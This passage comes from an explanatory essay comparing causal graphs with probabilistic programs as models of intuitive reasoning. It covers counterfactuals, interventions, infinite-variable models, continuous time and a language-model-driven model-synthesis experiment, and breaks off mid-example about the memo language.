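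Ibeling and Icard accept that this blocks the example, but think it is too strict to require every model to include times. They add that we sometimes don't know the order in which a system works. For instance, an image generator might draw clouds and blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

The image generator is a weaker example than Alf. Asking for a blue sky changes the generator's input, which is different from holding the sky fixed while the rest of the picture forms. A graph with a variable for the wording of the request could give the same results. The reply about time seems right for people. Someone who hears "Would Cam go if Bea were going?" can ask whether Bea is already on her way, so they know that the order matters even if it isn't stated in the question.

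### Five more students

An intervention on a program can also change how many people or objects exist. Icard describes an exam where students usually forget to bring pencils. A student is prepared if they brought a pencil or if there are enough spare pencils for everyone who needs one. Suppose all the students are prepared. Would all of them have been prepared if there had been five more students?

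That depends on why there were enough pencils. Somebody may have made sure that there was one for each student, or there may just have been plenty that day. Icard's program allows for both. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
1  M := random                          1 if somebody matches pencils to students
2  N := random                          number of students
3  C := N if M = 1, otherwise random    number of spare pencils
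4  for i from 1 to N: S_i := random     1 if student i brought a pencil
5  E := 1 if C is enough for every student without a pencil, otherwise 0
6  for i from 1 to N: A_i := 1 if S_i = 1 or E = 1, otherwise 0
```

In line 6, A_i is 1 if student i is prepared.

Icard doesn't specify the probabilities, so we will assume some. Ten students came, and students never bring pencils. M is 1 with probability 1/2. When M is 0, the number of spare pencils is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 19.

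We first update on the fact that all ten students were prepared. If M is 1, they are certain to be prepared, and if M is 0, they are all prepared half the time. The probability that M is 1 therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

We then set N to 15 and run the program again, keeping M and any random number of pencils as they were. If M is 1, the number of pencils rises to 15 and everyone is prepared. If M is 0, there must have been between 10 and 19 pencils, and half the time that is enough for 15 students. The probability that all 15 would have been prepared is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 83%.

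The second run uses variables that the first run didn't have, such as S_11 and A_11. A fixed causal graph would need spare nodes for them.

### Causes and definitions

In Icard's framework, one variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while we hold everything else fixed. By this definition, the number of students is a direct cause of whether student 7 brought a pencil, although it only determines whether there is a student 7. The definition also makes having a pencil a direct cause of being prepared, although having a pencil is part of what "prepared" means here. Icard acknowledges that his framework blurs the differences between these relations and causation.

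Icard also sees an advantage in this, because a program can handle both claims about causes, such as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken", and claims about the meanings of words, such as "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue". It can also handle questions like the one about the exam, which mix the two. He adds that it isn't obvious that people's minds treat the two kinds of dependence in fundamentally different ways.

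But intervening on a variable can give nonsense if its value is a matter of definition. We can hold A_7 at 0 while S_7 is 1, and the program will still run. The result describes a student who has a pencil and is unprepared, which the definition rules out.

The direction of these arrows can also be arbitrary. Icard notes that the number of students could instead have depended on the students. Suppose a program creates ten students and then sets N by counting them. It could make the same predictions as the original program, but holding N at 15 would still leave ten students, and the count would be wrong. To ask what would happen with five more students, we would have to intervene on the step that creates them.

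### The tortoise and the hare

Icard uses a race to show how a counterfactual works when events are partly random. The tortoise starts one place ahead and moves one place at each step. The hare stays still three times out of four, and otherwise jumps between one and seven places, with each distance equally likely. The race ends when the hare catches up.

```
T_0 := 1; H_0 := 0
while H_t < T_t:
    T_(t+1) := T_t + 1
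    H_(t+1) := H_t
    if flip(1/4): H_(t+1) := H_t + random whole number from 1 to 7
```

In the actual race, the hare jumped one place, stayed still, and then jumped three places to catch up at time 3. To find out whether it would have caught up if it hadn't jumped at time 1, we hold H_1 at 0 and keep the rest of the hare's luck the same.

| Time | Tortoise | Hare in the actual race | Hare with H_1 held at 0 |
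|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The hare would have been one place short at time 3. Whether it would have caught up by time 4 depends on a step that never took place, so the program has no earlier random numbers to reuse and draws new ones. The tortoise would be at 5, so the hare would need to jump at least two places. The probability of this is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about 21%.

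If we hadn't seen the race, holding H_1 at 0 would give the hare about a 38% chance of catching up by time 4. The probability falls to 21% because we know the hare stayed still at the second step and jumped only three places at the third.

Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, gives a general account of the hare's kind of luck. In this account, a program reads all its random choices from an endless tape of coin flips. Fixing the tape determines what the program does, with or without an intervention. The tape plays the role of the background variables in an SCM. The probability of a counterfactual is the share of tapes on which it is true, among those that fit any evidence we have.

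### A language for counterfactuals

Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, present a programming language, OmegaC, that works in much the same way. Every random quantity in OmegaC is a function of ω, which stands for all the randomness in the program. A counterfactual looks like this:

```
(Y | do(X → x)) | E
```

The part in brackets is the value Y would have had if X had been x. E is the evidence, which is outside the brackets because it comes from the world without the intervention. OmegaC keeps the values of ω that fit the evidence and computes Y for each one as though X had been x. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) applies the same principle to programs written as logical rules with probabilities.

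For example, a player chooses a number, and the game then draws one at random from 0 to 6. The player wins if the two numbers differ by at most one. Suppose the player chose 1 and lost. The game must have drawn 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the player had chosen 4, they would have won with a draw of 3, 4 or 5, so the probability of winning would have been 3/4.

This answer assumes that the game would have drawn the same number whatever the player chose. That is reasonable if a machine draws the number. But if the player spins a wheel, they might have spun it a moment later or a little harder after making a different choice. We could then infer little from the loss about the spin that would have happened, and the probability would be closer to 3/7, the chance of winning with a 4 when we know nothing about the draw. OmegaC can represent either case, but the programmer has to decide whether the choice affects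 the spin.

Most programming languages make this kind of question awkward to ask. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and y to x + 1. Most languages would store y as the number 1, so changing x afterwards doesn't change y. OmegaC stores the instruction "x + 1" and where to find x, and calculates y only when something needs it. It can therefore replace x with −1 and find that y would have been 0.

Tavares and colleagues also prove that `do` is more than shorthand for what the language could already express. They write two pieces of code that give the same results in every program without `do`, but different results in a program that uses it. One piece recalculates a value each time, while the other calculates it once and reuses it. So even if we know what a piece of code will produce in every program without `do`, we may not know how an intervention will affect it.

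Users of Pyro, another probabilistic programming language, can also compute counterfactuals by writing out each step of the calculation themselves, as *MultiVerse* (2019) explains. OmegaC's advantage is that a counterfactual is itself a random quantity, which can be part of a further question. In one example, we know that somebody intervened to prevent a diabetic patient's blood sugar from falling too low, but not when. OmegaC can treat the time of the intervention as unknown and infer it from the fact that the intervention worked.

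Tavares and colleagues also applied OmegaC to a simulated car crash. The program inferred from a single camera image how fast the car was moving before it hit a pedestrian. It then estimated that the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian if the driver had kept to the speed limit.

OmegaC can only intervene on something that has a name. In the expression 2 × (x + 2), the x + 2 has no name, so the programmer would have to rewrite the code to intervene on it. This matters when programs are used to model people, because two programmers could write the same theory with different intermediate steps, and so allow different interventions.

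### Interventions as edits

Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, treat an intervention as an edit to a program's source code. They want to know whether a student's belief in her ability affects her success at a research project, or whether only her skill matters. One line of their program draws her belief from a bell curve centred on her skill. They consider three interventions:

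- An imaginary pill that fixes her belief replaces the line with `belief = 5`.
- Encouragement from her advisor moves the centre of the curve up by 3.
- A test of her skills raises her average skill by 2 and makes her belief follow her skill much more closely.

Only the pill works like the interventions described so far, because it cuts the link between skill and belief. The others, which are closer to most real experiments, change how belief depends on skill, or how much skill there is, without removing the dependence.

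Witty and colleagues tried their method on simulated data from a program in which belief did affect success. With observations alone, the method gave that effect a low probability, but the probability rose as they added data from the experiments.

Editing a line and holding a variable fixed can give different results. To make Bea go by editing the program about Alf, we would change line 3 to `B := 1`. But Cam has already looked for Bea in line 2, so Cam goes too. If we instead hold B at 1 from the start, Cam stays home. Each method matches one meaning of "if Bea were going", and editing happens to agree with composition in this case. In Witty and colleagues' examples, the two methods agree because each variable gets its value once, before anything reads it.

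They leave it to later work to determine whether edits can also answer counterfactual questions. The difficulty is deciding what stays the same after an edit. Suppose encouragement would raise a student's chance of success from 40% to 60%, and she failed without it. If the edited program makes a new random draw, the probability that she would have succeeded with encouragement is 60%.

Suppose instead that her luck is a random number between 0 and 1, and that she succeeds if it is below her chance of success. Since she failed, her number was at least 0.4. With encouragement she would have succeeded if that number was also below 0.6, so the probability is 0.2 / 0.6 = 33%. The edit is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which answer is right.

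### Which random choices stay the same?

Even when we want to keep the same random outcomes, we have to decide which random choice in the new run corresponds to which in the old run. The simplest method is to reuse the old outcomes in order. This works if both runs make the same random choices in the same order, but an intervention can add or remove choices.

In the actual race, the hare's random choices were "jump", "1", "stay", "jump" and "3". When we hold H_1 at 0, the program still makes the first step's choices but discards the result, so the order stays the same. If we instead edit the program to skip those choices, and it reads the old list from the beginning, the hare jumps one place at the second step, stays still at the third, and jumps three places at the fourth. It reaches 4 while the tortoise is at 5, so its chance of catching up by time 4 is zero instead of 3/14.

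The same thing can happen when we add people. Suppose a program determines whether each student brought a pencil (probability 0.1) and then whether it rains (probability 0.5). Each event happens if the next random number on the list is below its probability.

| Random number | With three students | With four students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Ann has no pencil | Ann has no pencil |
| 0.05 | Ben has a pencil | Ben has a pencil |
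| 0.81 | Cal has no pencil | Cal has no pencil |
| 0.30 | It rains | Dee has no pencil |
| 0.74 | Not used | It stays dry |

According to this program, it would not have rained if Dee had come to the exam. Nobody would accept that, and it happens only because the program used for Dee the random number that had decided the weather.

We can avoid the problem by giving each random choice a name, such as "weather" or "student 4", and matching choices by name. Tavares and colleagues automate the naming by tying each choice to its place in the program. OmegaC keeps a separate count for each place, so the weather choice always uses the first random number for the weather line.

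But the answer then depends partly on the names. Suppose we ask whether anyone would have brought a pencil if Ben had stayed at home. If each student has their own random number, the answer is no, because Ann and Cal still don't have a pencil. If we instead assign the random numbers by order of arrival, Cal is now the second student and gets Ben's random number, so Cal has a pencil.

Naming by person seems right if students bring pencils from home. But suppose the previous class left pencils on the desks, and students sit down in the order they arrive. Cal would then have sat at Ben's desk and found the pencil there. The right names depend on where the pencils come from, so choosing names means making a claim about causes.

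We can't tell which names to use from data on who has a pencil, because with either scheme each student has a 10% chance of having one, however many students we add or remove. As with the two houses in the frozen-pipe example, the same probabilities allow different counterfactuals. *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?* (2023) shows that this also affects logic programs learned from observations. Somebody who knows how students get their pencils can choose between the schemes, and any program that models what they know would have to include that knowledge.

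### The same object in a different run

Choosing names is harder for objects nobody has identified. Suppose three aircraft are in the sky, but the radar shows only two blips because it missed one aircraft. Would there still have been two blips if there had been one fewer aircraft?

A program that numbers the aircraft from 1 to 3 might answer by removing number 3. The screen would still show two blips if number 3 was the aircraft the radar missed, which has probability 1/3 because the numbering is arbitrary. But a person would probably ask which aircraft we meant, since removing one the radar had detected would leave one blip and removing the one it missed would leave two. The program's 1/3 comes from a rule about which number to delete, and nobody chose that rule as a claim about aircraft.

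We could instead identify objects by where they came from. If the program creates each aircraft as a flight from a particular airport, we can ask what would have happened if the airport had cancelled its second flight of the day. The other flights keep their names and the outcomes of their random choices, so the question has a clear answer. Ibeling and Icard consider interventions on models with unknown objects difficult and leave them for later work.

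Identifying objects by their origins fails when the intervention changes those origins. Suppose two aircraft had left the airport in the opposite order. A program that names aircraft by order of departure would treat the first to leave as the same aircraft in both runs, so each aircraft would get the other's random values. An air traffic controller would say that the same two aircraft had left in a different order.

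## Could a causal graph match a program if it had enough variables?

A causal graph needs a node for every student or aircraft that an intervention might add, while a program creates these objects as it runs. Tavares and colleagues claim that causal graphs are equivalent to straight-line programs, which are finite lists of instructions without branches or loops. A computer carries out each instruction once, in order, much as we solve the equations of an SCM one at a time.

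The five-line program about the frozen pipe is close to this description, but its third line contains an "if". The graph represented that line with a single equation, because an equation can give different answers in different cases. If each branch has several steps, a graph can include variables for both branches and an equation that picks the right result. The graph then does more work than the program, which computes only the branch it needs, but the answers agree. A graph can also represent loops with a known maximum number of repetitions, so the difficulty comes from loops, and functions that call themselves, with no such limit.

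### Unfolding a function that calls itself

The eye-colour function described earlier is one example. Suppose it picks a colour at random one time in ten.

```
eye_colour(person):
    if flip(0.1): return a random colour
    if flip(0.5): return eye_colour(mother of person)
    otherwise:    return eye_colour(father of person)
```

To draw this as a graph, we start with a node for Ann and add arrows from her parents to her, from her grandparents to her parents, and so on. Ten generations contain 2,046 ancestors if no relatives had children together. This graph is too small for 31% of runs, because the chance that a run needs an eleventh generation is 0.9^11. To bring the share of runs that don't fit below 1%, we would need 43 generations, or about 18 trillion ancestors. The program visits only nine ancestors per run on average, because it follows a single line of descent and stops at the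 first random colour.

A graph with infinitely many nodes would never run out of ancestors, but its equations might no longer determine a single answer. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, give a simple example in which every variable copies the next one:

```
X1 = X2,   X2 = X3,   X3 = X4,   ...
```

This graph has no cycles, but its equations have two solutions: the variables can all be 0 or all be 1. In a finite graph without cycles, at least one variable has nothing to copy, and the values of the others are determined from there. The eye-colour function also calls itself repeatedly, but it avoids this problem because a run eventually reaches a random colour with probability 1.

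### When a program and an infinite graph agree

Ibeling and Icard prove that programs and SCMs with infinitely many variables can match, as long as both meet certain conditions. A typical variable in such an SCM is "the position of the 77th aircraft", which takes the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77 aircraft. The SCM has to meet two conditions:

- Every variable has a time, which is a whole number, and its equation uses only variables with earlier times.
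- A single program can work out the time of any variable, and can compute the variable's value from the values of the others.

An SCM that meets both conditions is called computable. The endless chain of copies fails the first condition because X1 would need a later time than X2, X2 a later time than X3, and so on. The times are whole numbers, so whatever time we choose for X1, we eventually run out of earlier ones.

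The program writes down a value for one variable after another and never changes a value it has written. It has to meet three conditions:

- We can give every variable a whole-number time so that intervening on a variable affects only variables with later times.
- Holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- Under every intervention, every variable eventually gets a value.

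The program may run forever, because it has infinitely many variables to fill in, but it must reach each one in finite time. An intervention can also fix infinitely many variables, if some program can compute which ones to fix and at what values.

The theorem states that every program of this kind has a computable SCM that gives the same outcome under every such intervention, and that every computable SCM has a matching program. A program and its matching SCM therefore agree on every statement of the form "if these variables had these values, that variable would have that value".

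Ibeling and Icard later extended the theorem to models with chance by supplying both the program and the SCM with an infinite sequence of coin flips. The two models match for each possible sequence, so they also agree on counterfactuals. However, the theorem doesn't establish which random choices should stay the same when a student is added or removed, because the SCM only reproduces what the program already does.

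### How the proof works

We can write an SCM as a program that goes through the variables one by one and solves the equations as needed.

```
for each variable X, in turn: calc(X)

calc(X):
    if X already has a value: stop
    compute X's equation; whenever it asks for a variable Y:
        if Y has a value:            use it
        else if Y is earlier than X: do calc(Y), then use the result
        otherwise:                   use 0
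    write the answer as the value of X
```

The chain of requests always ends, because each request is for an earlier time and only finitely many whole numbers come before any given one. Using 0 in the last case doesn't affect X's value, since X's equation can't depend on a variable that isn't earlier. If someone sets a variable from outside, the program uses that value and skips the variable's equation.

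To turn a program into an SCM, we need an equation for each variable. To evaluate the equation for X, we hold every other variable at its given value, run the program until it writes a value to X, and use that value.

These equations reproduce the program's results because of the second condition. Once the program has given every variable a value, holding all of them except X at those values does not change X, so the values satisfy the equation for X. The same is true for every other variable. The times ensure that each equation depends only on earlier variables, so there is no other solution.

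The program about Alf's neighbours shows what happens without the second condition. When Alf is in trouble, the program ends with A, B, C, D and E all at 1. To find what the equation for E gives, we hold A, B, C and D at 1 and run the program again. This time Cam sees that Bea is already on her way, so E stays at 0. The program's original result therefore doesn't satisfy the equation, so the SCM doesn't match the program.

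### Programs that the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover the eye-colour function as written, because Ann would need a later time than her mother, her mother a later time than her grandmother, and so on without end. Ibeling and Icard show that any finite number of links like these can all hold at once in a model of their kind, but an endless chain cannot. The theorem would cover the function if we added a first generation whose eye colours are all random.

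The third condition excludes some programs that look harmless. Suppose we add a finishing-time variable to the race between the tortoise and the hare. If someone holds the hare at the start forever, the race never ends and the variable never gets a value. A matching SCM would need an equation that returns "never" in this case. No program can compute that equation, because no matter how many steps it checks, the hare might still catch up later.

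We could instead let the SCM's equations fail to give an answer too. Ibeling and Icard note that every such SCM would still have a matching program, but some programs would have no matching SCM.

They take the theorem as support for treating programs that meet the conditions as causal models on a par with SCMs. That seems right, since these programs obey composition and the other rules SCMs obey. But the theorem doesn't give graphs an advantage as descriptions of what people know. Nobody could write out infinitely many equations, so in practice we would have to describe a computable SCM with a program. The proof's method for turning a program into an SCM also puts a copy of the whole program in every equation.

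### Stopping at thirty students

A fixed causal graph has a finite number of variables. With enough of them, it can predict ordinary events almost perfectly but still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

Suppose the number of students at an exam has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, and a graph has nodes for at most 30 students. Only 1.3% of exams have more than 30 students, so the graph can describe almost all exams. We then ask what would happen if more students came.

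| Students added | Exams with more than 30 students |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 15 | 84% |

If the exam room has 30 seats, the graph predicts that everyone will always have a seat. This prediction would fail in about one in 74 ordinary exams. With five more students at each exam, it would fail in about one in nine.

If we increase the number of nodes to 35, the share of exams that the graph can't describe after we add five students falls back to 1.3%. If we know that nobody will ask about adding more than 15 students, 45 nodes are enough to keep the share at 1.3% or below. So a fixed graph can match a program as closely as we like for any limited set of questions that we choose in advance. But people can usually answer questions about their intuitive theories that nobody planned for, such as what would happen if a hundred students came.

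### Some arrows are impossible to find

Even when a program has a matching SCM, we may be unable to draw its graph. If there are only a few variables and each takes only a few values, we can find every arrow by trying all the combinations. For example, to check whether the heating directly affects the pipe, we hold everything else fixed, switch the heating on and off, and repeat this for each kind of weather and pipe. But if a variable can be any whole number, we can never finish trying its values.

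Icard proves that finding direct causes in programs is only semi-decidable, which means that a search can confirm that an arrow exists but may never be able to rule one out. The search tries pairs of interventions that differ in one variable. It has to run many pairs side by side, a few steps at a time, so that one that never finishes can't block the others. The search eventually finds a pair that gives different results if one exists, and otherwise it goes on forever.

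A program with one line is enough to show the difficulty:

```
X2 := 1 if X1 is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, otherwise 0
```

X1 is a cause of X2 only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, but checking numbers one at a time could never show that there is no arrow from X1 to X2. The program meets all three conditions of the theorem, so a matching SCM exists whether or not its graph has that arrow.

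A proof can settle a particular case like this one, but Icard shows that no method can settle every case. We can replace the line above with any program that takes X1 as input and writes its answer to X2. X1 is then a cause of X2 exactly when the program's answer depends on its input. A general method for finding arrows would therefore let us determine whether any given program's answer depends on its input, and computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for every program.

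Icard also proves that if a program can list the arrows of a graph one by one, then that graph is the causal graph of some program, even if the graph contains cycles. We therefore learn very little about the graph of someone's intuitive theory from knowing that the theory is a program.

Checking whether a list of conditionals is consistent is easier. Ibeling and Icard show that an algorithm can always determine whether some model of their kind makes every statement on a finite list true. The problem is NP-complete, so known algorithms can be very slow on long lists, but it is no harder with infinitely many variables than with finitely many.

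For most programs people write, we can find the arrows by reading the code. In the physics engine, for instance, the blocks' positions plainly affect which blocks touch. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent us from finding the causes in a particular one.

### Models of continuous time

Whole-number times suit a program that works in steps, but a pendulum moves continuously. Between any two moments there is another, so no moment comes immediately before any other. We could approximate continuous time with very short steps, but Peters and Halpern object that the modeller would then have to design new approximate equations for each system, choose a step length, and check that the answers don't depend on it.

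A generalised structural-equations model is more flexible than an ordinary one because it doesn't need an equation for each variable. It links each combination of background conditions and an intervention directly to a set of possible outcomes. The only requirement is that if an intervention sets a variable to a value, the variable has that value in every one of those outcomes.

One of their examples is an electrical circuit with a voltage source, a capacitor (which stores charge), and a coil (which resists changes in current). The model has two variables for every moment, one for the charge and one for the current. The charge Q grows at a rate equal to the current K, and with the numbers they chose, the current changes at a rate of 1 − Q/4. The possible outcomes are the histories that agree with the intervention, contain no jumps except where someone intervenes, and follow each rule except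 while someone is setting the variable it governs. For example, while someone holds the current fixed, the rule for the current doesn't apply, but the rule for the charge still does.

The charge and the current start at zero, and the capacitor breaks if its charge goes above 6. If nobody intervenes, it breaks just after time 4. We can use the two rules to work out the highest charge under different interventions.

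| Intervention | Highest charge | Does the capacitor break? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | Yes |
| Set the charge to 0 at time 4 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Hold the current at 0 from time 3 to time 4 | 4.3 | No |
| Set the current to 0 at time 4 | 5.7 | No |

Emptying the capacitor at time 4 delays the break but leads to an even higher charge later, because the current is still flowing strongly.

Generalised models can also represent some situations that have only a few variables but don't fit an SCM. In another of Peters and Halpern's examples, Suzy plays a game with two shells and a dollar hidden under one of them. When she turns over one shell, the house turns over the other. She wins the dollar if she picks the shell hiding it. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, so no equation can compute her winnings from the state of the shells. A generalised model can link each choice directly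 to its result.

An SCM could also represent the game if we added a variable for Suzy's choice. Peters and Halpern consider this variable redundant because the intervention already describes her choice. But the example shows that when an SCM seems unable to represent a situation, it may only be missing a variable. Similarly, Bea needed separate variables for before and after Cam looks.

### What we lose without equations

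Without equations, we can no longer draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Peters and Halpern accept that we also lose tools that rely on the graph, such as the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observations.

Some general rules about interventions also stop holding. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) shows that composition can fail in a generalised model, and that an intervention can have several possible outcomes or none. We can require a generalised model to obey these rules. If it obeys all the rules that SCMs obey, has finitely many variables and values, and allows every intervention, then some SCM matches it exactly.

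A model without equations can still have a causal order. Halpern and Peters call a generalised model acyclic if we can order its variables so that intervening on one never changes the possible outcomes for those before it. The circuit model is acyclic because we can order its variables by time. For example, emptying the capacitor at time 4 can't change the charge at time 3.

Continuous time also makes it hard to say what caused a particular event. In Peters and Halpern's thermostat example, a house cools from 20 degrees to 18 while the heating is off. Switching the heating on for any part of that time would have left the house warmer. But under the definition they use, a cause can't include anything unnecessary, and every period when the heating was off contains a shorter one that would also have made a difference, so no period counts as a cause. They can avoid the problem by saying the cause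 was that the heating was off at a single moment, but only if the model allows interventions that last a single moment. They leave a more general definition as an open problem.

The most serious loss for a model of what people know is that the results of some interventions may not help us predict the results of others, as in the earlier program with one branch for each supposition. Suppose an SCM has ten yes-or-no variables. We can set each one to yes, set it to no or leave it alone, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible interventions, including doing nothing. Ten equations determine all the results. In a generalised model, each result could be unrelated to the rest, so we might not be able to predict the last one even if we knew the other 59,048. The circuit model avoids this because the same two rules determine the outcome of every intervention.

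## Do people carry one model of the world or build one for each situation?

A program can create as many aircraft as it needs, but it can use only the kinds of cause that somebody has written into it. A radar operator who hears that geese are crossing the region will expect more false blips. But the radar program has no line about geese, so somebody has to add one, just as they would have to add a node to a graph.

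Perhaps people can use such news because they carry one enormous model that already covers geese, radar and everything else they know about. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) explore the hypothesis that people instead build a small model for each new situation. They call any system that works this way a Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA).

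The argument for small models is mainly about cost. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations of values, but a thousand have about 10^301, and exact inference over that many is usually hopeless. An MSA therefore replaces the full calculation with a cheaper one:

```
P(answer | question, everything the person knows)
    ≈ P(answer | question, the relevant part of what they know)
    ≈ P(answer | small model)
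```

The first approximation fails if the person overlooks something that matters, such as the geese, and the second fails if the small model misrepresents what the person knows.

### From a sentence to a program

Wong and colleagues built a working MSA from the language model Llama 3.1 70B and the probabilistic programming language WebPPL. They tested it on short descriptions of sports tournaments. In one, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. The system handles this description in five steps.

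1. The language model translates each observation and question into code. The news about Kay becomes the condition that `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match` is true for Kay in match 1 and that Kay beat Avery. Nothing defines that long name yet, so it is only a placeholder.
2. The language model then writes down relevant background knowledge in English. For example, stronger athletes probably try harder, and muscle injuries are rare but weaken an athlete in later matches.
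3. Along with this description, it drafts a graph of which quantities depend on which. It produces eight versions of the description and graph, scores them, and keeps the best.
4. It writes a WebPPL program that defines every placeholder. In one such program, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of their strength.
5. WebPPL runs the program by rejection sampling and reads the answers from the runs it keeps.

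Suppose Kay's strength is 60, Avery's is 50, and both always make the same effort. Kay wins the first match 60 to 50. After the injury, Kay's pull falls to 42, so Avery would win a rematch.

The pipeline therefore uses both formalisms, because it drafts a graph before it writes the program. In simplified form, the graph for Kay's tournament looks like this:

```
effort in match              ← strength
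injured in earlier match     ← injured in match
pull in match                ← strength, effort in match, injured in earlier match
team's pull in match         ← pull in match
winner                       ← team's pull in match
```

Each name here stands for a family of variables. For example, "effort in match" covers every athlete in every match. The draft is closer to a causal grammar than to a fixed causal graph, but it becomes a fixed graph once we know who is competing. With four athletes and four matches between two teams, that graph has 80 variables. A graph of moderate size could therefore replace the program for this tournament, but it couldn't generate a different graph for the next one, as the program can.

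Wong and colleagues included the graph because the programs matched the English descriptions better with it. They expect a better program writer to need the graph less, so including it is not evidence that people draft graphs in their heads.

### The Model Olympics

The researchers compared the system with people in three experiments, using tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In all three sports, an athlete's strength stays constant between matches. Effort varies in tug-of-war and canoe racing, and shooting accuracy varies in biathlon.

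In one description, Peyton competes in three matches, with a different teammate each time, and loses all three. Each teammate wins both of their other matches. Participants answered eight questions about each tournament: three about athletes' strength, three about effort or accuracy in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match. They gave five answers to each question to show how unsure they were.

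| Experiment | Information about the sport | People judging | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full explanation of how the qualities decide a match | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | A brief description that names the qualities | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | A brief description, plus a new detail from another participant | 20 | 9 |

The new details in the third experiment included an energy drink, a bad night's sleep and an athlete's first competition. They came from 20 other people, whom the researchers had asked for a comment that would change their own prediction about an upcoming match.

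The system produced ten simulated participants for each tournament, each with its own program. Wong and colleagues compared the simulated participants' answers with those of the same language model working alone, which either answered directly or reasoned in words first. They regard the version that reasoned first as the MSA without its program, since it can still recall relevant knowledge but has no explicit model to run. In the first two experiments, they also compared people's answers with those of programs they had written by hand for each sport.

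The MSA's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They matched people's answers better than the language model's alone did, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. The gap was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, even though the two sports work in nearly the same way. Psychologists had already published similar tug-of-war problems, so the language model may have been trained on them. In the biathlon, the language model alone did about as well as the MSA.

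Some of the language model's errors came from giving too much weight to a surprising result. In one canoe tournament, an athlete's teams usually lost to a particular rival's teams but beat them once. People judged the athlete to be weak, while the language model rated the athlete as especially strong. A program is less prone to this error because it weighs the one win against all the losses and can attribute the win to unusual effort. Wong and colleagues describe this analysis as tentative.

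The comparison was somewhat uneven, however. When the language model wrote a program for one sport, its prompt included complete example programs that the researchers had written for the other two. When it worked alone, its prompt included the participants' instructions and the tournament, but no example programs. Some of the MSA's advantage may therefore have come from the researchers' knowledge of how such tournaments work. Giving the language model the same examples and letting it reason from them in words would help test this. Wong and colleagues also want to test newer reasoning models, which they expect to answer the questions better and write better programs.

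Participants' answers were noisy, so matching people as well as they match each other is also a modest achievement. The MSA missed some patterns in those answers. Its own answers barely changed between the first two experiments, while people's answers about canoe racing changed considerably when they had to supply the details themselves. People apparently filled the gaps in more varied ways than the language model did.

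### Would a fixed model have done as well?

In the first two experiments, the handwritten programs for each sport fitted people's judgments about as well as the MSA's programs, so we can't tell from these results whether people built a model on the spot or already had one. The results mainly show that a computer can write a suitable model from a description.

The third experiment is better evidence that people build a model for each situation, because the handwritten programs had no variables for energy drinks or pulled muscles. But Wong and colleagues didn't test a fixed model that could represent unexpected influences. Such a model could give each athlete one extra variable per match, called "condition", which multiplies their pull. A pulled muscle would set it to 0.7 from then on, and an energy drink might set it to 1.3 for a single match. Inexperience could lower it in every match.

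This model might do well because of how the researchers chose the comments. They started with 81 and kept nine, each about a single athlete and a single event or trait. They left out general comments about the world, such as that it was raining. Rain might affect every athlete or only those with worn shoes, and a "condition" variable could not show why.

The fixed model would still need something to translate "took an energy drink" into 1.3. That takes knowledge of energy drinks, which the language model supplies in the MSA. A useful experiment would let the same language model choose values for the "condition" variables in the fixed model and compare the results with those of newly written programs. If the two did equally well, the open-ended part of people's reasoning would be recalling what energy drinks do rather than building a new model.

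Retrieval is also the least explained part of the MSA. In a conference abstract, Wong and colleagues call the language model a stand-in for people's "distributional knowledge", or knowledge of which things tend to go together. But the model may have more information than the people it represents. Participants said they were unfamiliar with the biathlon, whereas the language model had probably been trained on a good deal of text about it. The system also mostly rearranged parts it already had. It could retrieve the fact that an injury matters later, but it often failed to write this into a program until the researchers gave it code for the order of events.

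As a compromise between carrying one model and building many, a person could store a very large graph and, for each question, copy out only the part that matters. The calculation would then be small even though the stored graph was large. This account differs from the MSA only if the small model a person uses contains something that was not in the stored graph, such as a cause the person has never thought about before.

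Another test might be whether a person's answers about one tournament conflict. Someone who builds a new model for each question could leave out different things each time, like the people who seemed to forget the ledge when nobody mentioned it, and so give inconsistent answers. Wong and colleagues showed all eight questions together, which would encourage participants to use a single model. If people rebuild the model each time, asking the questions separately, with the description still in view, should produce more conflicts.

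### A language for describing minds

Even if people build a separate model for each situation, the models have a lot in common. Models of other people, for example, all use beliefs and desires. According to Chandra and colleagues, this shared knowledge is part of the language in which people write the models.

Parab argues that programs could serve as one universal language for all concepts. Chandra and colleagues instead propose a separate language for each domain, and use one called memo as a model of an adult's theory of mind. Psychologists already use memo to write models of how people reason about others. Its basic statements include `knows`, `wants`, `thinks` and `chooses`.

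Their main example is about two people, Ali and Zoe, who each go to a bar after work. Suppose there are three equally good bars. Ali prefers one near his workplace and Zoe prefers a cheap one. In memo, we can write:

```
Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(-distance(bar)))
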